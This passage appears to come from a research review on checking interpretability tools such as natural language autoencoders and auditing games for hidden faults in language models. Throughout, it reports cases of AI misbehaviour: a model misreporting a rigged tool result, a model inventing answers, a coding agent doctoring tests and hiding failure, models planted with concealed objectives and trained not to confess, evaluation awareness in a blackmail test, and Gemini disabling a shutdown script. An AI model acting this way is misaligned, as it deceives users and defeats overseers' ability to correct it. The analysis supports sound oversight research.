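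The experiment used one small, fairly dated model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as in Anthropic's set-up for Qwen. Claims from Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 are true far more often, even though its FVE is lower, at 0.61. The 7.6% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to frontier models, but the comparison is good evidence that FVE does not measure truth.

### Audits of released NLAs

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each explanation into claims and checked them against the source text. For the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with about 76% for the NLAs of the two largest models (27 and 70 billion parameters).

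Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims and bad writing increased as FVE rose, whereas Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat in its own models. Lek and colleagues used a different judge as well as different models, so it is hard to know which change explains the different results.

A correct claim about what the model was thinking could count as unsupported if nothing in the source text confirmed it. Despite the errors, a second model that read only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. An NLA can evidently convey a lot about an activation even when its explanation is mostly unsupported.

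*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested whether the reconstruction depends on individual claims by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative, such as another name, and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. For the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, the change made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The 2% figure is a lower bound, since a related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, a false detail usually reduces the verbalizer's reward little or not at all, so RL does little to discourage false details.

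Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories for which he knew every fact. All five standard runs developed codes like the swapped cities, in which the reconstruction depended on false statements. When he substituted a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the false statements had little effect on the reconstruction, but true ones still affected it. Developers could run the same check on their own NLAs.

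A person overseeing a model needs to tell a true account of an activation from a similar false one, but NLA training never compares two accounts. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested the reconstructor in that person's place. Unlike a person, it could compare each account with the real activation. It picked the right account over accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed by one false claim, it picked correctly in 60% of 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. That sample is too small to be confident that the reconstructor does better than guessing.

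Another weakness of the test is that Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's own explanation as true and made the rival by adding a falsehood to it. If the original already contained many invented details, the reconstructor was comparing two partly false accounts, which may be harder to tell apart than a wholly true account and a false one.

### Proposed repairs

The most direct fix is to reward the verbalizer for being right. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* describes trying this on Qwen 3.6-27B. The new reward included a score for the share of names, numbers and similar details in an explanation that also appear in the source text. Over 800 steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE stayed at about 0.41–0.42.

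The author also found that wrong details can be useful to the reconstructor. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.22, while rewriting the topic and style lowered it by only 0.07. This may be consistent with Dingeto's 2% because he changed one claim at a time. A single wrong name may matter little when the other details still point to the same subject, but replacing them all removes that clue. The new reward improved the details without losing the information they carried. But it checks only for matching strings, so a verbalizer could earn it by attaching a real name to a false statement.

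Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead had a language model judge whole claims about the text and about what would come next. When they used these judgments as a reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For a notice about a Korean language event, the ordinary NLA invented a Berkeley student organisation and a club at Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement" that was "likely" at a university. Adding the reward only for the last 50 steps worked better, substantially improving accuracy with little extra vagueness.

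Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task because the usual one can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and the verbalizer correctly writes that it is horizontal. The reconstructor must still give one answer. If $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation, the lowest expected error for activations and estimates of length 1 is

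$$2-2\|\mu\|_2.$$

Right and left average to zero, as do all four directions, so the error is 2 with or without the explanation. The error doesn't reflect that the verbalizer's explanation ruled out half the possibilities.

Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor uses the explanation to remove the noise. Knowing that the activation is horizontal now helps, because a noisy copy that lies between right and up must have started as right. In all three models, a smaller share of claims was unsupported or contradicted than with standard training. For Gemma-3-12B, the share was 61% instead of 78%. The explanations stayed about as informative, but most of their claims were still unsupported.

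Dingeto's repair, called RECAP, changes the model under study. Simple classifiers read its activations during training and predict facts that the developer has chosen, such as which of 64 words appeared recently. The model's training loss becomes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}+w\,\mathcal L_{\text{heads}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting text, $\mathcal L_{\text{heads}}$ is the classifiers' error and $w$ sets its weight. The model therefore learns to keep those facts easy to read from its activations. On Pythia-160M, a new verbalizer's statements about which words had appeared were true 44–46% of the time, against about 6% without RECAP. A separate probe did better than the verbalizer, ranking a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, against 82% without RECAP.

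The probe also detected false claims chosen by an adversary. Dingeto let the adversary replace a true word in an explanation with whichever false one gave the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false claim. The probe still ranked true claims above the false ones 95% of the time with RECAP, but did no better than chance without it.

A developer has to build RECAP into training and decide in advance which facts to keep readable. For words outside the chosen set, the probe did no better than it did without RECAP. Like other probes, this one shows only what a model stores, not what it uses. A developer could train the classifiers to predict whether the coding agent had edited a test file, because the logs contain the answer. There is no similar record of whether the agent meant to deceive anyone, so a developer would have nothing to train a deception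 classifier on.

### From the input to the model's beliefs

Denamganaï distinguishes between truths about the input, about what an activation contains, and about the model's wider processing, such as its plans and intentions. Only claims about the input can be checked without already knowing what is happening inside the model. Nearly all the accuracy figures above are for claims about the input, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their confabulation results do not cover claims about a model's thinking.

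The error rate for beliefs could be higher or lower. An activation may not store the name of a chronicle, so the verbalizer has to guess it, but the same activation might strongly represent that the model is being tested. An NLA could then be reliable about evaluation awareness even if it often gets names wrong. Anthropic's tests of evaluation awareness and the success of NLAs in finding a planted fault give this some support. The many invented details are therefore not enough reason to dismiss everything an NLA produces about a model's beliefs.

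Accurate details don't show that a reading is right about the model's beliefs, either. The verbalizer first learned to describe thinking by imitating Claude's guesses, and it may still add a motive because the situation suggests one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer things the activation doesn't contain. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet was shown only maths problems and wrote explanations of how a model was solving them. The best of ten explanations allowed as good a reconstruction of the activation as the verbalizer's text, although a single explanation was usually worse. A convincing account of the model's reasoning can therefore come from the problem alone.

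Bazzani and Mossing tested something closer to a claim about processing. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right answer, then one in which it marked a wrong answer. Qwen sometimes got the last question wrong because of the square and sometimes would have given the same wrong answer without it. A judge had to use the NLA's text to tell the two cases apart.

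Performance improved during the first 100 steps of RL and then levelled off, and changes to the NLA did not help. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They also cite an experiment in which NLAs and several other tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. If activations do lack this information, an NLA would be a poor way to find out whether the coding agent doctored the tests *because* it wanted to pass them.

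The researchers had more success with invented facts. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up an answer without admitting it. The NLA's text for these answers included phrases such as "mock license records". When the model had invented nothing, only about 1% of explanations wrongly indicated that it had, so this kind of claim deserves more weight than an arbitrary detail. Even so, an investigator who read 200 explanations of an honest transcript would expect about two false alarms. The word "mock" might also describe the record without indicating that the model knew the record was false.

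The fact-checking repairs could make it harder to judge claims about awareness. Bazzani and Mossing's scoring rules neither reward nor penalize statements about the model's inner state. After such training, the NLA might correctly identify the coding agent's programming language, the file and the number of tests, then add that the agent knows it cheated. A reader would find the last claim more believable because the others were right, even though the fact-checking reward applied only to the others.

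## How is a lead turned into a tested claim?

A reading of what a model believes or intends is only a lead until somebody checks it against other evidence. Anthropic's researchers tried to check such readings in three investigations of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's system card described the investigations in February 2026, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to them in their May paper on NLAs. Comparing the two accounts sometimes shows whether an explanation came before the evidence for it.

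### English messages, Russian answers

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one example, someone wrote a despairing message at 3 a.m. about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. At the word "next", an early version of the verbalizer described the text as opening in Russian, and at "sitting" it described the text as broken English probably translated from Russian. An SAE feature for Russia also began firing at "next", which comes before "vodka" in the message.

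The mention of vodka could still have triggered the Russian reply, so the researchers changed it to champagne. The model still answered in Russian. They also checked whether the verbalizer tends to mention foreign languages regardless of what the model will do. In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, it repeatedly named the language the model would later use and hardly ever named another foreign one.

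These checks don't settle what the readings mean. The model may have taken the user for a Russian speaker, or it may just have been preparing to answer in Russian, which could also show in its activations well before the first Russian word. All five transcripts ended in a switch, so they can't show how often the verbalizer names a foreign language when the model goes on to answer in English. A developer could measure this on texts whose writers' native languages are known, such as the English essays that Bazzani and Mossing use to test NLAs, whose writers have nine native languages between them.

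Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers later found training data like this. The finding is good evidence because the search could have failed and the data doesn't depend on the verbalizer being right. It does not prove that the malformed data caused the switching. To test that, a developer could train one version of the model with the malformed pairs and one without them.

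The guess seems to have come before the discovery. The February card describes the readings but not the malformed data, and the May paper says the data was found later. Neither cites a dated record of the guess or says what would have counted against it. A large training set contains many kinds of error, so a long enough search might find an error that fits a vague guess, but this one was fairly specific.

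### The tool that returned 492

Automated audits found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported what a tool had returned. In one transcript, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the investigators had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

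Features for bugs and deception fired on this transcript, so Anthropic investigated whether the model meant to deceive the user. An attribution graph suggested that the model had already worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question. Its reply drew on both that answer and the tool's 492, but its own answer seemed to have more influence. Signs of deception appeared only when the model gave the answer and afterwards. Anthropic concluded that the model had not planned to deceive anyone but had then recognised that its report was misleading.

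The timing makes planned deception less likely, provided the tools would have detected a plan. But the graph explains where 491 came from better than it explains the false report. After computing 491, the model could have told the user that the tool's answer looked wrong. The model may have confused its own answer with the tool's, or it may have decided to correct the tool silently, and the graph is consistent with both explanations.

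A graph is much better evidence when researchers use it to predict the effect of an intervention. Šekrst and Geld cite an earlier Anthropic experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a feature for Texas leading to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". For the arithmetic problem, researchers could replace the feature for "ends in 91" and see whether the reported number changes. A test that is easier to run would use a problem too hard for the model to solve while reading it. If the proposed mechanism is right, the model should then report whatever the tool returns.

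It is unclear whether anyone predicted what the graph would show. In the February account, the deception features prompted the investigation and the innocent explanation came from the graph. In the May account, the verbalizer suggested that explanation and the researchers used the graph to validate it. Both accounts could be partly true of a long investigation. But if the explanation came from the graph, the graph can't also count as a test of it.

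### A belief nobody can observe

One of Anthropic's safety tests gives the model an opportunity for blackmail by revealing that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, the model's written reasoning never mentions a test, but one of the verbalizer's readings was "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

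The researchers had no independent record of the model's beliefs to compare with this reading. They therefore changed things that would very plausibly make the model more or less confident that it was being tested, and checked whether the rate of awareness in the readings changed in the same direction. Psychologists check anxiety questionnaires in a similar way, by seeing whether scores rise before an exam.

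To calculate $M$, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls. An automated grader judged the verbalizer's reading for each token, and one positive judgement was enough to count the transcript as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 readings by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. This shows that the grader interprets the readings much as they do, but not that the readings are true.

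A rule that needs only one positive reading in 50 magnifies small error rates. If 0.1% of readings are false positives and the errors are independent, the rule wrongly flags about 5% of transcripts, and at 1% it wrongly flags about 39%. The researchers therefore needed to know how often the rule flags transcripts of ordinary use.

| Change | Predicted effect on measured awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
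| Evaluations instead of real use | Higher | 4% (2 of 50) for coding transcripts from inside Anthropic; above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations |
| Steering towards awareness of being tested | Higher | Higher on all six evaluations tried |
| Steering away from it | Lower | Lower on all six |
| More realistic prompts | Lower | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, with several differences within noise |

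On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. A harder control used real conversations flagged for harmful requests or attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Measured awareness was low there too, though not zero, so the verbalizer doesn't describe every such request as a test.

The coding control has only 50 transcripts. Two were flagged, so the true flag rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, and an evaluation with a rate slightly above 5% may be no different from ordinary use. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the verbalizer or the grader was probably responding to the topic.

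The steering test is also less independent of the verbalizer than it looks. The researchers subtracted activations on a matched control prompt from those on a prompt that said the model was being tested, then added the difference at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads. The verbalizer would therefore probably mention testing more often even if the model's belief hadn't changed.

The realism test avoids this problem because it changes only the prompt. For example, Claude rewrote an exam question about a chemical compound as a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. But a result of "equal or lower" measured awareness on all eleven evaluations is weaker than it sounds, because measured awareness can't fall where it was already zero.

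Šekrst and Geld point out that none of the three tests rules out a rival explanation. The readings may reflect an internal state that tracks how artificial a prompt is, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, without any belief about being tested. To separate these explanations, researchers could keep a benchmark question unchanged and add a believable reason for asking it, such as a student revising for an exam. This should weaken any belief about being tested while keeping the question's formatting the same.

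The measure also missed awareness that the model had put in writing. On the blackmail evaluation, the model's responses mentioned the possibility of a test more often than the readings did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to sampling only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, but even readings from tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. In February, an earlier version of the measure showed very high rates of awareness on the same evaluation. The researchers claim only that the measure moves in the right direction, so a rate of 20% does not mean the model is 20% sure it is being tested.

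The predictions were only partly fixed in advance. The logic of the tests determined their directions, leaving little room to choose them afterwards, and the February card had already used the rule of one positive in 50. But that card had also reported that steering lowered awareness on the blackmail evaluation, so this part of the May result was not a new prediction. The researchers based the 5% line on the coding transcripts after seeing how many of them the rule flagged.

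### What an intervention can rule out

Another experiment on Opus 4.6 comes closer to a causal test of a reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked the model for a random odd number but included a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in the verbalizer's text. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model at a single token with the difference between the two outputs. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than when they steered with a random direction.

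The comparison with a random direction makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. The choice of edit in the reward experiment also rules out the explanation that steering simply made the edited-in words more likely, because the researchers never edited the text to ask for odd numbers. In a similar experiment, they had changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and steering might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

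Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker interpretation, in which the steering works like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the internal state affects the choice of number, but not that the state is a belief. Small changes to the prompt also alter the behaviour, and the experiment doesn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

Comparing against random directions also doesn't correct for a search among meaningful ones. In the February card, Anthropic suppressed four directions related to testing or fiction. Suppressing only one of them, which contrasted an AI "undergoing testing" with one "having a conversation", clearly increased misbehaviour in its audits. Anthropic reported the results for all four, so readers can take the selection into account, but anyone who relies on the most effective direction in a safety case should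 test it again on fresh scenarios.

An intervention can also stop working when the prompts change. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 small and studied features that fire for particular names in the indirect-object task. When Munigety changed the names, subject matter or wording of the prompts, the features' causal effects weakened substantially, even where their firing patterns didn't change. Even on the original kind of prompt, switching off fifteen of these features at once left the model correct 98% of the time. A developer therefore needs to repeat the intervention on new prompts, not just check that the feature still fires.

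### When are two methods independent?

Researchers often support a finding by showing that two methods agree. Let $A$ and $B$ be positive results from the two methods and $C$ the claim. Once $A$ is known, $B$ multiplies the odds of the claim by

$$\frac{P(B\mid A,C)}{P(B\mid A,\bar C)}.$$

Suppose two methods each detect a real problem 60% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. A positive result from the first method is then $0.6/0.05=12$ times as likely if the problem is real as if it isn't. If the methods' errors are unrelated, the ratio for the second result is also 12. But if the second method also raises a false alarm in half the cases where the first does, the ratio for the second result is only $0.6/0.5=1.2$, and it adds very little evidence.

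The SAE and the verbalizer both pointed to Russian at the word "next", and both read activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. Their agreement is good evidence that the activation contained something related to Russian, but weaker evidence of how the model used it. The champagne edit and the search of the training data add more evidence because they don't rely on either tool.

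Methods can share text as well as activations. Claude wrote the examples used to start training the verbalizer, rewrote the evaluation prompts, and judged whether the new versions were more realistic. If Claude has a fixed idea of what a test looks like, the examples, prompts and judgments could all reflect it. The NLA's readings may also repeat much of the transcript. Denamganaï cites a finding by Anurin that NLAs released for open models largely summarise their input, and that one model's reconstructor can use explanations written for another model. An investigator who reads the transcript and then the NLA's text may therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

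Developers can measure this by running both methods on cases with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake.

Training data is a useful independent source, but usually only the developer can access it. Someone searching it should also look for data that rival explanations predict. In the Russian case, a rival explanation might predict many conversations in which real Russian speakers write in English and receive answers in Russian. Finding only the malformed pairs would favour the original hypothesis, while finding both kinds of data would leave the question open.

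### Predicting the effect of an edit

The champagne edit tested an explanation by using it to predict how the model would answer a slightly different prompt. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test on a large scale. They developed the method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), through Anthropic's fellows programme.

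CHIVE first runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users. Another model looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response. The question then stays fixed. An automated investigator edits the prompt in 5–15 ways, samples 30 new responses each time, and measures how often the behaviour occurs. Finally, a separate judge scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

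In one investigation, Google's model Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing a function called randomNum. The call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, but 26 of Gemma's 30 responses gave the range as 2 to 9. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained this mistake, which supports the explanation that the original names caused it.

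Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test interpretability tools. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit would substantially change a behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was at most 15. Another model described each edit without access to the result. Opus had only the transcript in one condition, and in the others it could also use an NLA, an SAE, or an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations).

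The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that Opus rated a randomly chosen edit with an effect above one without an effect. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 with the transcript alone, 0.812 with the SAE, 0.810 with the activation oracle and 0.808 with the NLA. The tools also did not help on a second model, Qwen3-8B, or when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Gemini's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the NLA.

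The NLA usually mentioned the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, both of which were already visible in the transcript. It explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only three of the 479 edits that had an effect. It also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would do nothing. As a result, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. An investigator who relied on the NLA in this way would dismiss more real causes.

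Similar tools have helped investigators find faults in model organisms. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves concepts in the activations that nothing in the prompt explains, which makes the fault easier to notice. In natural behaviour, the cause is usually a detail of the prompt. Success with model organisms may therefore be weak evidence of how well a tool explains behaviour that nobody planted.

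The study is limited evidence about Anthropic's own investigations. It tested open models, whose NLAs may be less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, and most of the behaviours were simpler than a model misleading a grader. It also excluded steering, because predictors that could change the activations might nearly run the experiment they were meant to predict. In a post on Anthropic's website, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence". They add that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have inferred from the transcript alone.

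They also tested whether anyone needed an NLA to think of the explanations in the Opus 4.6 cases. They described the behaviours to two older Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and asked each for five hypotheses, ten times per behaviour. Both models listed the precomputed answer first every time. Opus 4.1 included malformed training data in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, in these cases it was probably harder to decide which hypothesis was true than to come up with the hypotheses.

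A CHIVE investigation costs about one or two dollars, plus the cost of running the model under study, so Anthropic could easily use the method on the language switching. It could rewrite the vodka message in idiomatic English while keeping its content and, in a separate edit, change the subject but keep the odd phrasing. If the model was reacting to signs of translation, only the first edit should stop it from answering in Russian.

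CHIVE's investigations also provide training data for models that predict their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on claims about themselves and about each other. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so there was no sign that they had private information about themselves. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite for Qwen3.6-27B. After training to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate role, Qwen detected misbehaviour with an average AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model reading the transcript. Two other models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers attribute partly to their not sharing Qwen's weights. But both also scored well below the outside model, which had no such training, so the training may have worked badly for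 them. Until this is clearer, a developer shouldn't assume that a model's report about itself is independent of the transcript.

### Testing usefulness instead

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) proposes a different way to validate exploratory work. The company's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. The team concluded that it had learned little from these scores about whether SAEs were useful. It now recommends measuring progress on a *proxy task*, which researchers can measure on today's models and which tracks a longer-term safety goal.

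The team still sees value in research driven by curiosity. It advises researchers to explore in a setting that resembles future safety problems, set a time limit (its own target is two weeks), and then find a proxy task on which their insight should help. They may choose the task after exploring, but should move on if they can't find one. The team also wants results stated in terms of behaviour. In its view, showing that steering increases blackmail is better evidence than showing that a feature whose label mentions evaluation awareness is causally active.

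The main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had only a partial understanding of the model, but they showed that the 0% result was misleading.

However, success on a proxy task doesn't show that the original interpretation was right. The direction might have raised the rate by making Sonnet 4.5 less cautious in general, whether or not it recognised a test. Google DeepMind acknowledges that such side effects are hard to rule out, and reports that several directions stopped the model from writing about being tested without making it blackmail anyone. An investigator who kept trying directions until misbehaviour increased would still need fresh data to test the result.

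The gap is smaller when the proxy task tests a prediction drawn from the interpretation. A Google DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They concluded from the model's written reasoning that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This supports their explanation, though a model with a weak preference for finishing its work might also have obeyed a clearer order.

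For the coding agent, a pragmatic team might use the feature "concealing a mistake" to build a monitor that flags doctored tests. If the monitor caught 90% of them on new tasks with few false alarms, a safety case could cite that result regardless of what the feature represents. The result would support a claim about the monitor, but it wouldn't support the claim that the agent doesn't conceal failed work from users.

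## Do reassuring and worrying findings need the same evidence?

The usual evidence that the coding agent does not conceal failed work is that investigators looked for concealment and found none. This proves little unless they would probably have found concealment if it were there. When investigators do find something worrying, how often they would find the same thing in a harmless model matters more.

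### What an empty search is worth

Let $p$ be the probability of a problem before the search, $s$ the sensitivity of the search and $f$ its false-alarm rate. Investigators can find nothing because the model has the problem and they missed it, which has probability $p(1-s)$, or because the model is fine and they raised no false alarm, which has probability $(1-p)(1-f)$. The probability that the problem is there after an empty search is therefore

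$$P(\text{problem}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

By the same reasoning, the probability of a problem after a worrying finding is $ps/[ps+(1-p)f]$. The table shows the results of both formulas for a model that reviewers initially think is 10% likely to have a problem.

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Chance of a problem after an empty search | Chance of a problem after a finding |
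|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 9.0% | 25% |
| 50% | 5% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 90% | 5% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 1% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 95% | 50% | 1.1% | 17% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% makes a finding much more convincing but hardly changes how reassuring an empty search is. Raising the sensitivity from 15% to 90% makes an empty search far more reassuring. A developer who cites an empty search therefore needs to know its sensitivity above all, and a reviewer who cites a worrying finding needs to know the false-alarm rate.

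Nobody has measured the sensitivity of an open-ended search like the one Anthropic ran on Opus 4.6, and METR's main disagreement with the company was also about sensitivity. An empty search can still be some evidence of safety when its sensitivity is unknown. A reviewer who thought sensitivities of 15% and 90% equally likely could use the average and conclude that an empty search had lowered the risk from 10% to 5.3%. But most of that reduction would come from the reviewer's guess about the tools. A colleague who was sure the sensitivity was 15% would get almost no reassurance from the same search.

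Sensitivity also varies from one problem to another. Suppose that half of the 10% is for a bad goal that affects nearly everything the model does, which the search would catch 90% of the time, and half is for one that matters only in rare situations, which it would catch 10% of the time. An empty search lowers the total to 5.5%, but nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the second goal. A second empty search with the same method lowers the total only to 4.8%, while one with a different method that catches either goal half the time would lower it to 3.0%.

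### Measuring sensitivity with planted faults

Developers can't easily measure sensitivity on natural faults, because they don't know which models have them. But they can plant faults and count how many of them investigators find. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a secondhand account of the interpretability researcher's thinking, describes an early version called the auditing game. One researcher alters an image classifier, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then tries to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes. The aim was to test whether researchers could catch problems reliably rather than by luck.

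In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues played the game with a language model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is impressive, but with only four attempts the true success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. People also can't play again once they know the answer, so later researchers replaced them with AI agents.

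Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same altered model to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. The agent could talk to the model and, in some conditions, use an NLA, use an SAE, or search the training data. A report succeeded only if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, so noticing the chocolate without finding the reason for it was not enough.

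Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. This is a real improvement on a hard task. But if a safety search detected 15% of the problems it was looking for, finding nothing would lower a 10% risk only to about 9%.

That may be too pessimistic, because a safety reviewer mostly needs to know whether investigators would notice a problem, and noticing a problem is easier than explaining it. NLAs mainly helped the agents connect an odd habit to reward models. They did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found.

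Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of faults. They planted 14 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each fault in two ways, with example conversations and with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

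The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58% without looking inside the target. Interpretability tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models that had learned their faults from documents. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the average by three to four percentage points.

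One of the planted faults closely resembles the coding agent's. When a programming problem is impossible, the model writes code that produces the answers the tests expect and presents it as a complete solution. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a useful clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the fault. To learn how sensitive a search is, a developer therefore has to test the investigator and the tool together.

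The sensitivity also depends heavily on how the researchers planted the fault. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, finding nothing would lower a 10% risk to 5.4% in the easiest case and 8.3% in the hardest. The 5% is assumed, because these experiments had no harmless models. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent had to submit ten guesses every time, so it would have reported ten faults in a harmless model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that auditors initially flagged all three harmless models in a blind audit.

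Finding every fault in a small test doesn't show that the miss rate is low. If investigators miss a fraction $m$ of faults, the chance that they find ten out of ten is $(1-m)^{10}$. This stays above 5% until $m$ reaches 26%, so a developer who has found all ten can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 faults without a miss, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. The faults also need to be independent, and AuditBench's 56 models have only 14 distinct faults, all planted in the same original model.

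### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

These limits apply to natural faults only if investigators find such faults about as easily as planted ones, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's representations, whereas a fault that emerges in ordinary training may be more diffuse. Karvonen and colleagues suspected something similar when interpretability tools failed to help on natural behaviour.

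The researchers also know what they planted, which can influence how they set up the tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLA on activations from just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would not have that hint about which layer to read.

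Some differences between planted and natural faults make the planted ones harder to find. Researchers train models with planted faults to resist questioning, while a natural fault may appear openly in the model's written reasoning. So sensitivity measured on planted faults may not always be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which training method best imitates future models, and recommend testing tools on models trained with many different methods.

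When users or monitoring reveal a natural fault, developers could also check whether the earlier search had flagged it. The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview would count as a failure on this measure because it missed the most concerning behaviours. A tally of these checks would probably still overstate the search's sensitivity, because it would leave out faults that nobody discovers.

### The Jacobian lens

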